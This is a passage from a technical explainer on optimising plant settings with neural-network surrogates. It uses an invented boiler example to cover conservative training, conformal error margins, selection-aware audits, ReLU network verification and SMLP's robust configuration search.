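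In each training round, the method samples some records, takes 50 gradient steps from each using the current network, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. The final search starts from the best record and also takes 50 steps, so that it stays in the region where training made the network's predictions pessimistic. A more powerful search, such as an exact solver, could leave that region.

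If α is too small, the network still underestimates costs, and if it is too large, the search stays close to settings already in the data. Because a suitable α depends on the scale of the outcomes, the method scales all outcomes to a common range and limits the gap between the two averages rather than fixing α. One limit worked for all the continuous tasks and another for all the discrete ones. The method performed best on four of seven design tasks, which included designing superconducting materials and robot shapes.

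The paper proves that, under several assumptions, the network is not over-optimistic near the data. The size of the pessimism depends on α and on how the search moves, so it is not an estimate of the network's error. The method was designed for a single objective. On the boiler, a pessimistic fuel prediction would not make the tubes safer, so engineers would also have to train the temperature prediction to be too high at the configurations the search reaches.

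### What old data alone can support

Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine when offline optimisation, a search without new measurements, can succeed. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier proofs that good average accuracy is not enough for the search to succeed. One, by Balkanski and Singer, concerns a family of convex cost functions with values between 0 and 1. These functions are easy to minimise once known, and a moderate number of random samples is enough to predict them well on average. Yet no method can guarantee a result within about 0.5 of the minimum unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of settings, because the position of the minimum depends on a hidden grouping of the settings that ordinary samples almost never reveal.

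This is a worst case, and exponential growth is not a problem with two or three settings. But it shows that for some problems with many settings, no validity domain or training method can make up for missing measurements.

Qian and colleagues then prove that accuracy along the path of the search is enough in three kinds of problem. In one of them, a program builds a set by repeatedly adding the item with the greatest predicted benefit, and an item adds less benefit as the set grows. With exact values and ten items, the result is guaranteed to be at least 65% as good as the best possible set. By their formula, this guarantee falls to 59% if each value the program uses is within 1% of the truth, and to 30% if each is within 10%. For convex costs and gradient search, the slopes must be accurate instead. Engineers cannot confirm either condition from the old data alone, because the path depends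 on the trained network and may go outside the recorded data.

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, argue that a network only needs to put designs in the right order. They train it on pairs of designs, one of which is known to be better, with the loss

max{0, β − (h(better) − h(worse))},

where h is the network's score. The loss is zero once the better design leads by at least β. Most of their pairs match one of the top designs in the data with one of the rest, so training concentrates on the distinction that matters to the search.

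Lyu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the ranking error that grows with the distance between the best designs and the data. They conclude that no offline method is reliable when this distance is large, but an upper bound cannot establish that, because the true error may be well below it. The impossibility proofs that Qian and colleagues collect are better support for such a claim. Lyu and colleagues also found, on a standard test function, that ranking errors rose with distance from the data.

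On five standard design tasks, their method had the best average rank of the seven they compared. But each method could propose 128 designs, and only the best one counted. This suits a laboratory that can test 128 samples and discard the failures, but in a plant every proposal that operators apply has to be safe.

Ranking also can't replace ordinary training for a safety limit. Lyu and colleagues note that a ranking loss does not fix the scale of the network's output, so the output cannot be compared with the 580 °C limit. Methods that match slopes have the same problem. Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, point out that adding a constant to a function doesn't move its maximum, and so train the network to reproduce slopes instead of values. A boiler network that predicts the temperature 12 °C too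 low everywhere has perfect slopes, but the tubes could still overheat. Ranking and slope matching are therefore suitable for the cost, but the temperature needs a network trained on actual values.

In another approach to unfamiliar designs, Fadhel and colleagues generate many artificial functions that resemble the real one near the data and train the network on those first, because slopes become unreliable when there are few data. *ROOT* (Dao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) uses similar artificial functions to learn how to turn poor designs into good ones. Both methods improved benchmark results, but they assume that the real function behaves like the artificial ones where there are no data, and only a measurement there can test that assumption.

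### The cost of staying near the data

The main objection to validity domains is that the best settings may lie outside them. If operators have always run a boiler with too much air, a search confined to their records can't measure the fuel saved by using less air. In the fuel example, fuel use can be as low as 100 at an air supply of 0.2, but if the domain ends at 0.3, the lowest fuel use within it is 105.

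In Zhu and Burer's tests on a pricing problem with a known answer, the median violation of a limit was 11% as large with the extended hull as with a box, but the predicted revenue was almost 11 times further from the true optimum. They also set avocado prices for eight US regions with a demand model learned from sales records. Without a domain, the predicted weekly profit was $45.8 million, with prices at the allowed maximum of $2.00 in seven regions. It fell to $39.5 million with a box, $38.0 million with a hull and $32.5 million with the extended hull. Nobody knows the true profit at any of these prices, so the $13.3 million difference between no domain and the extended hull may be lost profit, removed prediction error, or both.

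The design benchmarks provide some evidence that searching beyond the data can find better designs. In the superconductor task, the best design in the data scored 0.400, and Lyu and colleagues' method reached 0.506. But these benchmarks give the methods mostly poor designs and withhold better ones. A plant whose operators have improved its settings for years may have less to gain.

Engineers can widen the domain gradually by measuring slightly outside it, adding the result to the data, retraining the network and redrawing the boundary. For the boiler, lowering the air supply from 0.3 in steps of 0.05 would give fuel uses of 101.25, 100 and 101.25. The rise at the third step would show that the best setting is near 0.2, so three measurements would recover the whole saving that the original domain excluded. If the tubes warm by 40 °C per unit of air removed, each step adds 2 °C, so operators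 can stop well before the limit.

The steps should be small. When Zhu and Burer enlarged the extended hull by 5% of the diameter of the whole search range, without adding data, the relative error on the Beale function rose from 0.09 to 0.83, and the benefit on the pricing problem disappeared. The same enlargement slightly lowered the error on the Qing function, though, so the right step size depends on the plant.

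New measurements may not be worth their cost or risk. For high-risk uses, Lyu and colleagues suggest studying methods that can abstain. At a plant, such a method would keep the current settings unless the data clearly supported better ones.

### Errors inside the domain

Restricting the search to a validity domain does not limit the network's error within it. Thind and colleagues call a surrogate optimistic wherever the true value of a constraint is higher than the predicted one, and this can happen among the training points as well as outside them. Using distance from the data to bound the error requires a further assumption about how quickly the outputs of the plant and the network can change with the settings.

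One example is the boiler whose operators added air when the tubes ran hot. Its network predicted 561 °C at an air supply of 0.35, but on a day with unfavourable coal the metal would have reached 586 °C. The boiler has often run at 0.35 with the tubes at 561 °C, so every kind of domain, including the extended hull, would normally admit the setting.

The domain could exclude this setting if the records included the disturbance caused by the coal, d, and the domain covered d as well as the air supply. Under the operators' rule, d = 100(x₁ − 0.5), so the records lie on a diagonal line. On a day with d = 10 °C, a box would still allow an air supply of 0.35, but the hull allows only 0.60, which the operators would have chosen anyway. The hull prevents the overheating but leaves nothing to optimise until someone tests other air supplies under those conditions.

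Weather and feedstock should be part of the domain even though the search can't change them. If today's weather is outside all past records, the domain contains no permitted settings, and the program needs a fallback such as the operators' usual settings. A change that nobody measures, such as an unrecorded switch of coal or a layer of ash on the furnace walls, doesn't alter the domain, so a setting that was safe last year can be well inside it and still overheat the tubes today.

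## Measuring the error at the settings the search selects

A validity domain limits where the search can go, but engineers still need to know how wrong the network is at the settings the search returns. They can attach an error estimate to every prediction or measure the outcome at settings the search has picked. Error estimates take less work, but engineers usually calibrate them on data the search did not choose.

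### From an interval to a margin

An interval around a prediction is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, called its coverage. For a temperature limit, only the upper end matters. If u(x) is the distance from the prediction to the upper end, the search has to satisfy

f̂(x) + u(x) ≤ limit,

so u(x) is a margin that can differ from one configuration to the next.

An ensemble gives such a margin based on how much its networks disagree. Suppose ten networks, each trained on a different random sample of the invented boiler's records, predict temperatures for one configuration with an average of 571 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C. If errors follow a normal curve with that standard deviation, the metal has a 95% chance of staying below 571 + 1.64 × 4 = 577.6 °C, so the margin is 6.6 °C. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*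 (Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative from Maragno and co-workers that requires a chosen share of the networks, such as 90%, to meet the limit individually. The solver then has to handle every network at once, which becomes too slow for large ensembles.

Disagreement between the networks cannot reveal an error they all share. Ten networks trained on records from the operators who added air when the tubes ran hot would all learn the same wrong effect of air. Their margin would then be close to zero even where the prediction is 25 °C too low.

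A Gaussian process is a statistical model that treats the plant's response as a random smooth function. The engineer specifies how much the response varies overall, s, and the distance over which it changes noticeably, ℓ. From the measurements, the model then calculates a mean and a standard deviation for every configuration. In one common version, the standard deviation at a distance d from a single exact measurement is

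s·√(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)).

With s = 20 °C and ℓ = 0.2, the standard deviation is 4.9 °C at a distance of 0.05 and 15.9 °C at a distance of 0.2. The margin therefore grows as the search moves away from the data, but the rate depends on the engineer's choice of s and ℓ. If ℓ were 0.4, the standard deviation at a distance of 0.2 would be only 9.4 °C. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) note in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* that neither ensembles nor Gaussian processes come with guarantees about how far their intervals can be trusted.

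Conformal prediction sets its margin from measured errors. The engineer sets aside calibration data not used in training, calculates how far the network underestimated the temperature at each point, and sorts these errors. With 99 calibration points, the 90th smallest error is the margin for 90% coverage. If the next configuration comes from the same source as the calibration points, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the margin. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors. For the boiler's held-out errors, which have a standard deviation of 3 °C, the margin would be about 3.8 °C.

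The basic method gives every configuration the same margin. Ovalle and colleagues instead train a second model, û(x), to predict the size of the network's error, and divide each calibration error by the predicted size. If q is the 90% value of these ratios, the margin is q·û(x), which is wider where errors tend to be larger. They calculate q before the search starts, so extra calibration data do not slow the solver.

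### Why the stated coverage fails

The argument about the 100 places requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration points and the new one would not change their joint probabilities. A configuration chosen by a search is not exchangeable with randomly chosen ones. It may lie in a region with few calibration points, and even where there are many, the search tends to select configurations that the network's error makes look better than they are.

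Ovalle and colleagues extend their guarantee to configurations in the optimisation problem by assuming that, once it is known whether a configuration is really safe, passing the model's check does not change the chance that the interval contains the truth. This assumption is hard to defend when the search exploits the model's errors. If an unsafe configuration passes the check, its whole interval is below the limit while the true temperature is above it, so the interval does not contain the true temperature. They report that their method reached its target rate of safe answers in their case studies, but in Thind and colleagues' tests a 90% margin hardly reduced violations. Engineers therefore cannot rely on the assumption for a new problem.

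Ma and Zhao calibrated an ordinary conformal bound on 120 measured candidates, with a stated failure rate of 20%, for 16 combinations of task, model and training data. On fresh random candidates, the bound failed 12% to 23% of the time, close to the stated rate. They then had each model pick the best of 100 candidates and checked the bound only on those picks. The failure rate ranged from 0% to 99%, and nothing in the calibration data showed which models would do badly.

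### Weighting the calibration data towards the search

Fannjiang and colleagues call the underlying problem feedback covariate shift. An engineer fits a model to training data and uses it to choose the next configuration. That configuration therefore depends on the training data and comes from a different distribution, although the plant's response to any given configuration stays the same.

Their repair gives more weight to calibration points in places the search favours. In the simplest version, the engineer trains the network on one part of the data and keeps the rest for calibration. Each calibration point then gets the weight

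w(x) = p_search(x) / p_data(x),

where p_search is the probability density with which the search returns x, and p_data is the density of the data there. The new configuration gets a weight too, and the method counts its unknown error as infinite to be on the safe side. The margin is the error at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total.

Suppose the boiler has 200 calibration points, of which 20 have a low air supply. The network underestimates the temperature by 5, 6, 7, ..., 24 °C at those 20 points, and by at most 4 °C at the other 180. Without weights, the 90% margin is 5 °C. Now suppose the search chooses low air 90% of the time, and that within each region its choices are distributed like the calibration data. Each low-air point then has a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, each other point has a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, and the margin for a low-air configuration rises to 23 °C. If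 only two of the 200 points had low air, the new configuration alone would hold 31% of the total weight, so no finite margin would give 90% coverage and the data could not support the choice.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The original data must be independent draws from one distribution. Hourly plant records are not, because each hour resembles the one before.
- The engineer must know both densities. For a simulator the sampling density is known, and running a randomised search many times gives an estimate of the other one. An exact solver that always returns the same point has no density over continuous settings, so the search needs some randomness.
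- The data must be able to occur everywhere the search can go.
- The plant's response to a given configuration must not change, which excludes gradual fouling unless the model takes it as an input.

Even when these conditions hold, the coverage is an average over many repetitions of the whole process, not a probability for a particular configuration.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, all already measured in a laboratory. They trained models on 96 to 384 variants and drew designs at random, favoring those with high predicted brightness. The actual coverage of their 90% intervals stayed close to 90% and never exceeded 92.4%. When training data were scarce and the preference for high predictions was strong, many intervals spanned the entire range of brightness and so were useless. In a second test, they used a neural network to design proteins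 for the shell of a virus. At the strongest preference, more than 17% of the designs had infinite intervals.

They recommend using the intervals to decide how hard to push a search. For red fluorescence, pushing harder kept raising the predicted brightness, but beyond a moderate level, the lower end of the interval exceeded the brightness of an existing protein less often.

*Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Choi, 2026) applies weighted bounds to individual designs and accepts a design only if its lower bound exceeds a target. In a one-dimensional test with errors placed by hand, the surrogate predicted that all the candidates met the target, but only 41% did. Ordinary conformal bounds with 90% stated coverage held for 41.6% of the candidates. The weighted bounds held for 99.0% and accepted 16.7% of the candidates, with a false-acceptance rate below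 0.5%.

That test used the exact distribution from which the candidates came. When Choi estimated that distribution from data, most of the bounds became too wide to justify accepting any candidate. The theorem also covers only one fresh candidate at a time, so it does not cover the further selection an engineer makes by calculating bounds for 300 configurations and keeping the best one.

*Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) estimates the weights for searches whose density has no explicit formula. Engineers often search, measure, retrain and search again, as Liu and Oliveira did with their turbine blade. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to these repeated rounds, in which each choice depends on all the earlier ones. Its general formula works for any distribution with a density,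 but using it requires knowing that density and summing over every possible ordering of the data. The paper also derives practical versions for cases where the rule used to choose each point is known. The guarantee still requires the plant's response to stay the same throughout.

### The selection-aware audit

An audit avoids the need for densities because it runs the search and measures what comes out. Ma and Zhao's version has five steps:

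1. Fix the trained network and define a failure, for example a true temperature above 580 °C.
2. Draw a pool of N candidates at random from the source that the real search will use.
3. Let the network choose the candidate with the best prediction.
4. Measure the outcome at that candidate only, and record whether it failed.
5. Repeat with a fresh pool.

If the true failure rate is ρ, the chance that none of n audited choices fails is (1 − ρ)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an engineer needs 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes at least 299 choices without a failure. The engineer has to fix the number of choices and the permitted failures in advance, because extending the audit after each failure would invalidate the confidence level.

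| Failure rate to rule out | Rounds with no failure permitted | Rounds with one failure permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

An audit of random candidates can miss the failures that matter. Suppose the network is badly wrong about a fraction p of all candidates. If it always ranks those candidates first, it fails whenever the pool contains at least one, which has a probability of

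1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

This failure rate is about N·p when N·p is small. An error rate of 0.1% among random candidates can become a failure rate of 9.5% with pools of 100 and 63% with pools of 1,000. To rule out a 1% failure rate with pools of 100, a random audit has to show that p is below about 0.01%. That takes roughly 30,000 measurements without a failure, compared with 299 to show that p is below 1%.

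A random audit can also be too pessimistic, because the network's errors may be at candidates it would never choose. In Ma and Zhao's tests, two linear models built the same way had bad predictions for 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. When each chose from pools of 1,000, one never failed and the other always did. An audit result for one trained network is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the design and training method are identical.

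### Predictions may propose, only measurements may certify

According to Ma and Zhao, a program may use predictions freely to decide what to try next, but it should rely on measurements alone when it rejects a candidate for good, stops the search or reports a guaranteed value. A bad network wastes measurements under this rule, but they prove that the search still reaches correct conclusions with the stated probability, however bad the network is, if the confidence intervals for its measurements are valid.

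They also show how a search can fail without the rule. In their example, the network ranks a worthless candidate above a good one. The program adds the network's predictions to its data as if they were measurements, and its confidence intervals narrow as the entries accumulate. After enough rounds, it certifies the worthless candidate without having measured anything. Something similar can happen on a plant if software fills gaps in the temperature record with the network's estimates, because a later test against that record partly compares the network's predictions with its own output. The rule still allows conformal intervals, which use measured errors to calibrate predictions.

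A guarantee based on measured errors can be limited to errors in the dangerous direction. Suppose an audit of random candidates shows that the network underestimates the temperature by more than τ for at most a fraction p of them. If the network then picks a setting x from a pool of N such candidates, the true temperature is at most τ above the predicted temperature f̂(x) with probability at least 1 − N·p. For N = 100, this lower bound is 99% when p = 0.01%, but zero when p = 1%, which guarantees nothing. Auditing the candidates the network chooses, instead of random ones, removes the factor N.

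Certifying that a choice is close to the best in its pool takes many more measurements than certifying that the network does not overrate its choices. In one of Ma and Zhao's synthetic tests, with pools of 100 and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the first took at least 5,990 measurements and the second about 250. They prove that no other audit design could substantially reduce the larger number. On a plant, missing a slightly better setting only costs money, so the guarantee against overrating is usually the one that matters for safety.

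### Tests on 432 fitted models

Ma and Zhao's main experiments concern machine learning rather than plants. In two tasks, the candidates were settings for training a standard prediction model, 1,152 in one task and 576 in the other. In the third, they were 15,625 neural-network architectures from a public benchmark. The true result for every candidate was already available, so Ma and Zhao could calculate exactly how much would be lost by using each surrogate's choices.

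They fitted 432 surrogates of six types, half of them on representative data and half on data from the worse half of the candidates. For each surrogate, they estimated how often a fresh random candidate beat the surrogate's own choice by more than a set tolerance. Across the six combinations of task and data, the rank correlation between this audit statistic and the loss from the surrogate's choices in pools of 100 was between 0.89 and 0.99. R² predicted the quality of the choices less well, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80, the lowest being on the network architectures.

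The highest correlations are partly due to the size of the audits. Ma and Zhao used thousands of simulated rounds, so the statistic was close to a direct measurement of the performance they compared it with. With 120 rounds, which is closer to what a user could run, the correlation fell to between 0.80 and 0.94, but it was still higher than the correlation for R² in every combination.

They also counted the measurements needed to find an architecture in the top 1%. Random search needs 100 on average. An audited surrogate picking from pools of 100 chose a top-1% architecture about a quarter of the time, so it needed about four measurements per success, a 25-fold reduction. That reduction applies only when the training and audit measurements are spread over a very large number of designs. Including the 200 training measurements and 120 audit measurements, the reduction was 14-fold for a project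 that needs 100 designs and 6-fold for one that needs 25. By the same formula, a project that needs only one design would take about 324 measurements, over three times as many as random search.

The comparison with random search also favors the surrogate, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge, because methods that learn from each measurement would need fewer measurements than random search does. Their paper is a preprint from August 2026, and they had not released the experiment code when they posted it. The 299-round calculation follows from elementary probability and does not depend on the experiments. The experiments are evidence that audits can be used to distinguish good surrogates from bad ones, but nobody has yet shown that the savings in measurements carry over to boilers or reactors.

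### Auditing a model of a plant

A plant search usually solves one problem for the current load, weather and fuel, rather than picking from a random pool. Engineers can adapt the audit by drawing these conditions at random from the range they expect, running the full search for each, and measuring the configuration it returns. The 299-round calculation still applies if the rounds are independent and the conditions resemble those in later use.

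Each round on a boiler requires applying an unchecked configuration and waiting for the temperatures to settle. At four hours a round, 299 rounds would take 50 days, and the furnace would foul in the meantime. If the true failure rate were 5%, about 15 rounds would overheat the tubes. On a simulator that takes ten minutes per run, the audit could take about 50 hours, without risk to the boiler.

An audit on a simulator shows only whether the surrogate agrees with the simulator. In the earlier example of a fouled boiler, the simulator gave 578 °C where the metal was at 587 °C, so the audit would record this configuration as safe. If plant measurements show that the metal runs up to 9 °C hotter than the simulator predicts, the engineer can count every simulated temperature above 571 °C as a failure. How far the engineer can trust this correction depends on the evidence that the difference stays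 within 9 °C at the configurations the search chooses.

A few trials on the plant are still useful, because the size of each error contains more information than a pass or fail. Twenty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 14%. Suppose instead that engineers measure the metal temperature at 19 configurations that the search chose under randomly drawn conditions. If the next choice arises in the same way, there is at most a 5% chance that the network underestimates its temperature by more than it did at any of the 19. This is conformal prediction again, with calibration points that the search selected.

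The engineers can add that largest error to each later prediction and reject any choice whose total exceeds the limit. At most 5% of all choices would then be both accepted and too hot, although the share among accepted choices could be higher. If they put the new margin into the search instead, the search will return different configurations, and they will have to measure the errors again.

Engineers also have to judge a low failure rate against the number of decisions. A search that runs every hour makes 8,760 choices a year, so a 1% failure rate means about 88 failures. The failures may also all occur under the same conditions. If the search fails on every day with a certain kind of coal, and the boiler burns that coal on 0.5% of days, a 299-round audit has a 22% chance of never drawing such a day. Its conclusion that fewer than 1% of choices fail would be correct, but operators would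 face a failure every time the boiler burned that coal. Engineers should run a separate audit for conditions that are rare and dangerous.

Chen and colleagues note that researchers usually judge surrogates by their accuracy on stored data rather than by what they contribute to decisions. Even a simulator audit improves on this, because it tests the network together with the search and the limits.

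### When an audit lapses

An audit result applies to one trained network, one search procedure and one source of candidates or conditions. A retrained network needs a new audit even if its average error is lower, because retraining changes where the errors are. A new cost function, margin or solver also requires a new audit, because the search may select different configurations.

After a failed audit, the measurements at the chosen configurations are valuable training data. In a synthetic test, Ma and Zhao added errors to perfect predictions until the model no longer passed. When they corrected the highest-rated candidates first, the model passed again after 50 to 530 corrections, but when they corrected candidates at random, it still failed after 6,400. The engineer then needs new rounds to audit the corrected model, because it has been trained on the measurements from the old ones.

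A change in conditions also invalidates an audit. If a fraction β of the candidates in a pool of N now comes from a different source, the share of choices that fall below their guaranteed value could in theory rise by N·β. With pools of 100, a shift of 1% is therefore enough to remove any guarantee. When Ma and Zhao tested such shifts by mixing weak architectures into the pools, the failure rate rose more slowly than this. It was supposed to stay at or below 20%, and first exceeded that limit when the shift reached about 20%. A new audit of 120 rounds restored a valid guarantee in all 48 cases. Because the size of a shift is rarely known on a working plant, Ma and Zhao advise repeating the audit after any change instead of estimating how much of the old guarantee still holds.

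Repeating an audit on a simulator does not detect fouling in the boiler until someone updates the simulator with new measurements from the plant.

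## Proving properties of the network

Verification covers every configuration in a region, not only the ones that engineers measure in an audit. A solver can verify a ReLU network because its predictions follow from a finite set of formulas.

### One neuron as four inequalities

Four inequalities can replace Fang and Serra's encoding of a neuron with weighted sum g, output h and yes-or-no variable z. If L and U are lower and upper bounds on g over the region, with L negative and U positive, the inequalities are:

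h ≥ g, h ≥ 0, h ≤ g − L(1 − z), h ≤ U·z.

As before, the neuron is on if z = 1 and off if z = 0. The bounds U and −L replace the constants H and H̄.

### A network solved by hand

Suppose a very small network predicts the boiler's metal temperature from the burner tilt x alone, on its scale from 0 to 1. It has two neurons:

h₁ = max{0, x − 0.2}, h₂ = max{0, x − 0.7}, T̂ = 560 + 30h₁ − 80h₂.

Engineers want to prove that T̂ never exceeds 576 °C. The first neuron's weighted sum ranges from −0.2 to 0.8, so its upper inequalities are h₁ ≤ x − 0.2 + 0.2(1 − z₁) and h₁ ≤ 0.8z₁. The second neuron's sum ranges from −0.7 to 0.3, so its upper inequalities are h₂ ≤ x − 0.7 + 0.7(1 − z₂) and h₂ ≤ 0.3z₂. The two yes-or-no variables, z₁ and z₂, give four cases to check.

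| z₁ | z₂ | Possible tilt | Prediction | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 | 560 | 560 °C |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 554 + 30x | 575 °C |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 to 1 | 610 − 50x | 575 °C |
| 0 | 1 | None | – | – |

The network's true maximum is 575 °C, at a tilt of 0.7, so the property holds for every tilt. A gradient search starting at a tilt of 0.1 would find no slope there and stop at 560 °C.

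A global solver finds the network's optimum to within a small tolerance and proves that the result is optimal to that tolerance. As it works, it tracks the best value it has found and a bound that no value can exceed. The bound is valid even if the engineers stop the solver early. If the solver had found only 572 °C but had already shown that no tilt gives more than 575.8 °C, that bound would prove the 576 °C property.

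### Why the cost grows

Each neuron that could be on or off in the region doubles the number of cases, so fifty such neurons give more than 10¹⁵. GAMS's *Speed vs. Guarantees* (2025), a post from a vendor of optimisation software, describes the encoding as "exact but combinatorial".

Solvers avoid most of the cases by first letting each z take any value between 0 and 1. The upper inequalities for a neuron then combine into

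h ≤ U(g − L)/(U − L),

which for the first neuron is h₁ ≤ 0.8x. The predicted temperature can then be no higher than 576.8 °C, which is slightly too high for the proof. So the solver splits the problem on the first neuron. With z₁ = 0 the prediction is at most 560 °C, and with z₁ = 1 it is at most 575 °C. This completes the proof, and the solver never had to decide the second neuron.

The bounds L and U also affect how much work the solver does. If the engineers had used −10 and 10 for the first neuron, the first calculation would have given an upper bound of 717.5 °C. The final answer would be the same, but on a larger network such loose bounds would make the solver split many more cases.

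Some neurons need no decision. If the engineers consider only tilts up to 0.6, the second neuron is always off, and its z disappears from the problem. Other neurons are settled during the search. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a method for working out which neurons must be on or off, given those the solver has already fixed. In the example, switching the first neuron off limits the tilt to 0.2, which forces the second neuron off too. The number of undecided neurons is therefore a better guide to the running time than the size of the network, and a proof over a narrow validity domain can be much quicker than one over the whole range of settings.

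### Faster but looser bounds

Bound propagation passes ranges through the network one layer at a time, without splitting into cases. The simplest form computes a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. For the small network, h₁ lies between 0 and 0.8 and h₂ between 0 and 0.3, so the prediction cannot exceed 560 + 30 × 0.8 = 584 °C. This bound is too high because it combines h₁ = 0.8, which requires a tilt of 1, with h₂ = 0, which requires a tilt of 0.7 or less. Better methods use linear bounds that depend on the tilt x, such as h₁ ≤ 0.8x, and lower the limit to 576.8 °C.

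A loose bound can prove that a property holds, but not that it fails. An upper bound of 576.8 °C proves that the prediction stays below 580 °C, but it does not show whether the prediction stays below 576 °C. To find out, the engineers have to split the problem into cases or look for a counterexample. Bounds tend to loosen through the layers of a deep network, because each layer starts from the enlarged ranges of the layer before.

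Verification tools differ in how they combine exact and loose calculations. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) calculates the set of possible outputs layer by layer, as a collection of flat-sided regions, and checks whether any of them overlaps an unsafe region. *PEREGRiNN* (2020) uses a relaxed problem, similar to the one with fractional z, to reduce the number of cases.

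*SMLP* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2024) names Marabou and α,β-CROWN among the dedicated tools for verifying neural networks. Citing a review of the first three years of VNN-COMP, a competition for such tools, it notes that dedicated verifiers scale to much larger problems than general-purpose exact solvers. But most of these verifiers use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors can build up, so engineers shouldn't rely on a proof that holds by only a tiny fraction of a degree. Competition results also may not predict how well a verifier will handle a particular boiler network, so a trial run on that network is more informative.

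### Settings that must work within a tolerance

Operators can't hold a plant at exactly the configuration a solver returns, because valves settle slightly off their targets, parts wear, and manufactured components differ. SMLP (Symbolic Machine Learning Prover) searches for a configuration that meets the limits in the model and still meets them after any change within a chosen tolerance. Researchers at the University of Manchester and Intel developed it, building on a method from their *Selecting Stable Safe Configurations for Systems Modelled by Neural Networks* (2020).

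Let x be the configuration to choose, x′ any configuration near it, and w the conditions that nobody controls, such as load and weather. SMLP solves the formula

∃x [ η(x) ∧ ∀x′ ∀w ∀y ( θ(x, x′) → ( y = f̂(x′, w) → φ(x′, w, y) ) ) ].

The symbol ∃ means "there exists", ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". The condition η(x) restricts the choice of configuration, and θ(x, x′) holds when x′ is within the tolerance of x, which usually means that no setting differs by more than r. The requirement φ contains the limits and the range of conditions over which they must hold.

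For the boiler, the engineers could use the formula to look for an air supply and a tilt that keep the predicted temperature at or below 574 °C at every load from 70% to 100%, even if each setting is off by 0.02. An ordinary set-point search holds the load fixed. If the engineers have already chosen x and set the tolerance to zero, the formula reduces to an ordinary verification problem.

A tolerance can also be relative. In the toy example in SMLP's user manual, one setting can only be 2, 4 or 7 and has a tolerance of 10%. If SMLP chooses 4, the requirements must hold for every value from 3.6 to 4.4.

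### Proposing and refuting

The words "for every" inside "there exists" make the formula hard to solve. In a note released with their data, Brauße and colleagues report that Z3 and CVC4, two leading solvers for logical and arithmetical constraints, cannot solve such formulas directly. These programs are SMT solvers, where the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories. Given constraints without "for every", an SMT solver either returns values that satisfy them or proves that none exist. SMLP therefore replaces the full formula with a series of simpler questions:

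1. The solver looks for a configuration that meets the requirement. If none is left, no acceptable configuration exists.
2. It then looks for a counterexample, a configuration within the tolerance of the proposed one that fails the requirement. If it proves that there is none, SMLP accepts the proposal.
3. If it finds a counterexample, SMLP rules out every configuration within the tolerance of that counterexample, since all of them would fail for the same reason, and returns to the first step.

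Suppose the tilt in the small network must be between 0.5 and 0.7, the predicted temperature must be at most 572 °C, and the tolerance is 0.05. The solver might first try a tilt of 0.60, where the prediction is exactly 572 °C. The prediction at 0.65 is 573.5 °C, so SMLP rules out all tilts within 0.05 of 0.65, from 0.60 to 0.70. A second candidate, 0.57, fails because the prediction at 0.62 is 572.6 °C. The third, 0.54, is acceptable because the highest prediction within its tolerance is 571.7 °C, at 0.59.

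With continuous settings, this loop could go on forever, excluding smaller and smaller regions. SMLP prevents this by ruling out all configurations within r + δ of each counterexample, for some small positive δ. Each new proposal is then more than r + δ from every earlier counterexample. Since its own counterexample lies within r of it, any two counterexamples are more than δ apart, and only a finite number of such points fit within bounded settings. Because it excludes this wider region, SMLP can miss a configuration that is acceptable with a tolerance of r but not with a slightly larger one.

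To optimise a quantity, SMLP adds an outer loop. The method maximises the worst value within the tolerance:

maximise over x the minimum of f̂(x′) over all x′ with θ(x, x′).

The algorithm picks a target value and runs the propose-and-refute loop to find out whether any configuration achieves the target throughout its tolerance. It raises the target if one does and lowers it if none does. Each step halves the remaining interval, and the search stops when the interval is no wider than a chosen accuracy ε. For a cost, the signs are reversed.

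### Results on Intel's models

SMT solvers can take a long time to find good proposals. *Combining Constraint Solving and Bayesian Techniques for System Optimization* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2022) therefore looks for proposals and counterexamples first with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the values seen so far and uses it to choose the next point to try. Bayesian optimisation cannot prove that no counterexample exists, so the SMT solver still does every such proof. The paper proves that the combined procedure always finishes and that its answers are correct up to the chosen ε and δ.

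They tested it on six neural networks from Intel's Electrical Validation Lab. The networks model the signal quality of transmitters and receivers on a channel to a peripheral device. The table gives the best signal quality that each version had proved achievable throughout a tolerance region, with ε = 0.05.

| Network | SMT solver alone | With Bayesian search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, unfinished after 2 days | 0.95, unfinished after 2 days |
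| 2 | 0.80, unfinished after 2 days | 1.00 in 2.3 hours |
| 3 | 0.95, unfinished after 2 days | 1.00, unfinished after 2 days |
| 4 | 0.50, unfinished after 2 days | 1.00 in 9 minutes |
| 5 | 0.80, unfinished after 2 days | 0.95, unfinished after 2 days |
| 6 | 0.50, unfinished after 2 days | 1.00 in 18 minutes |

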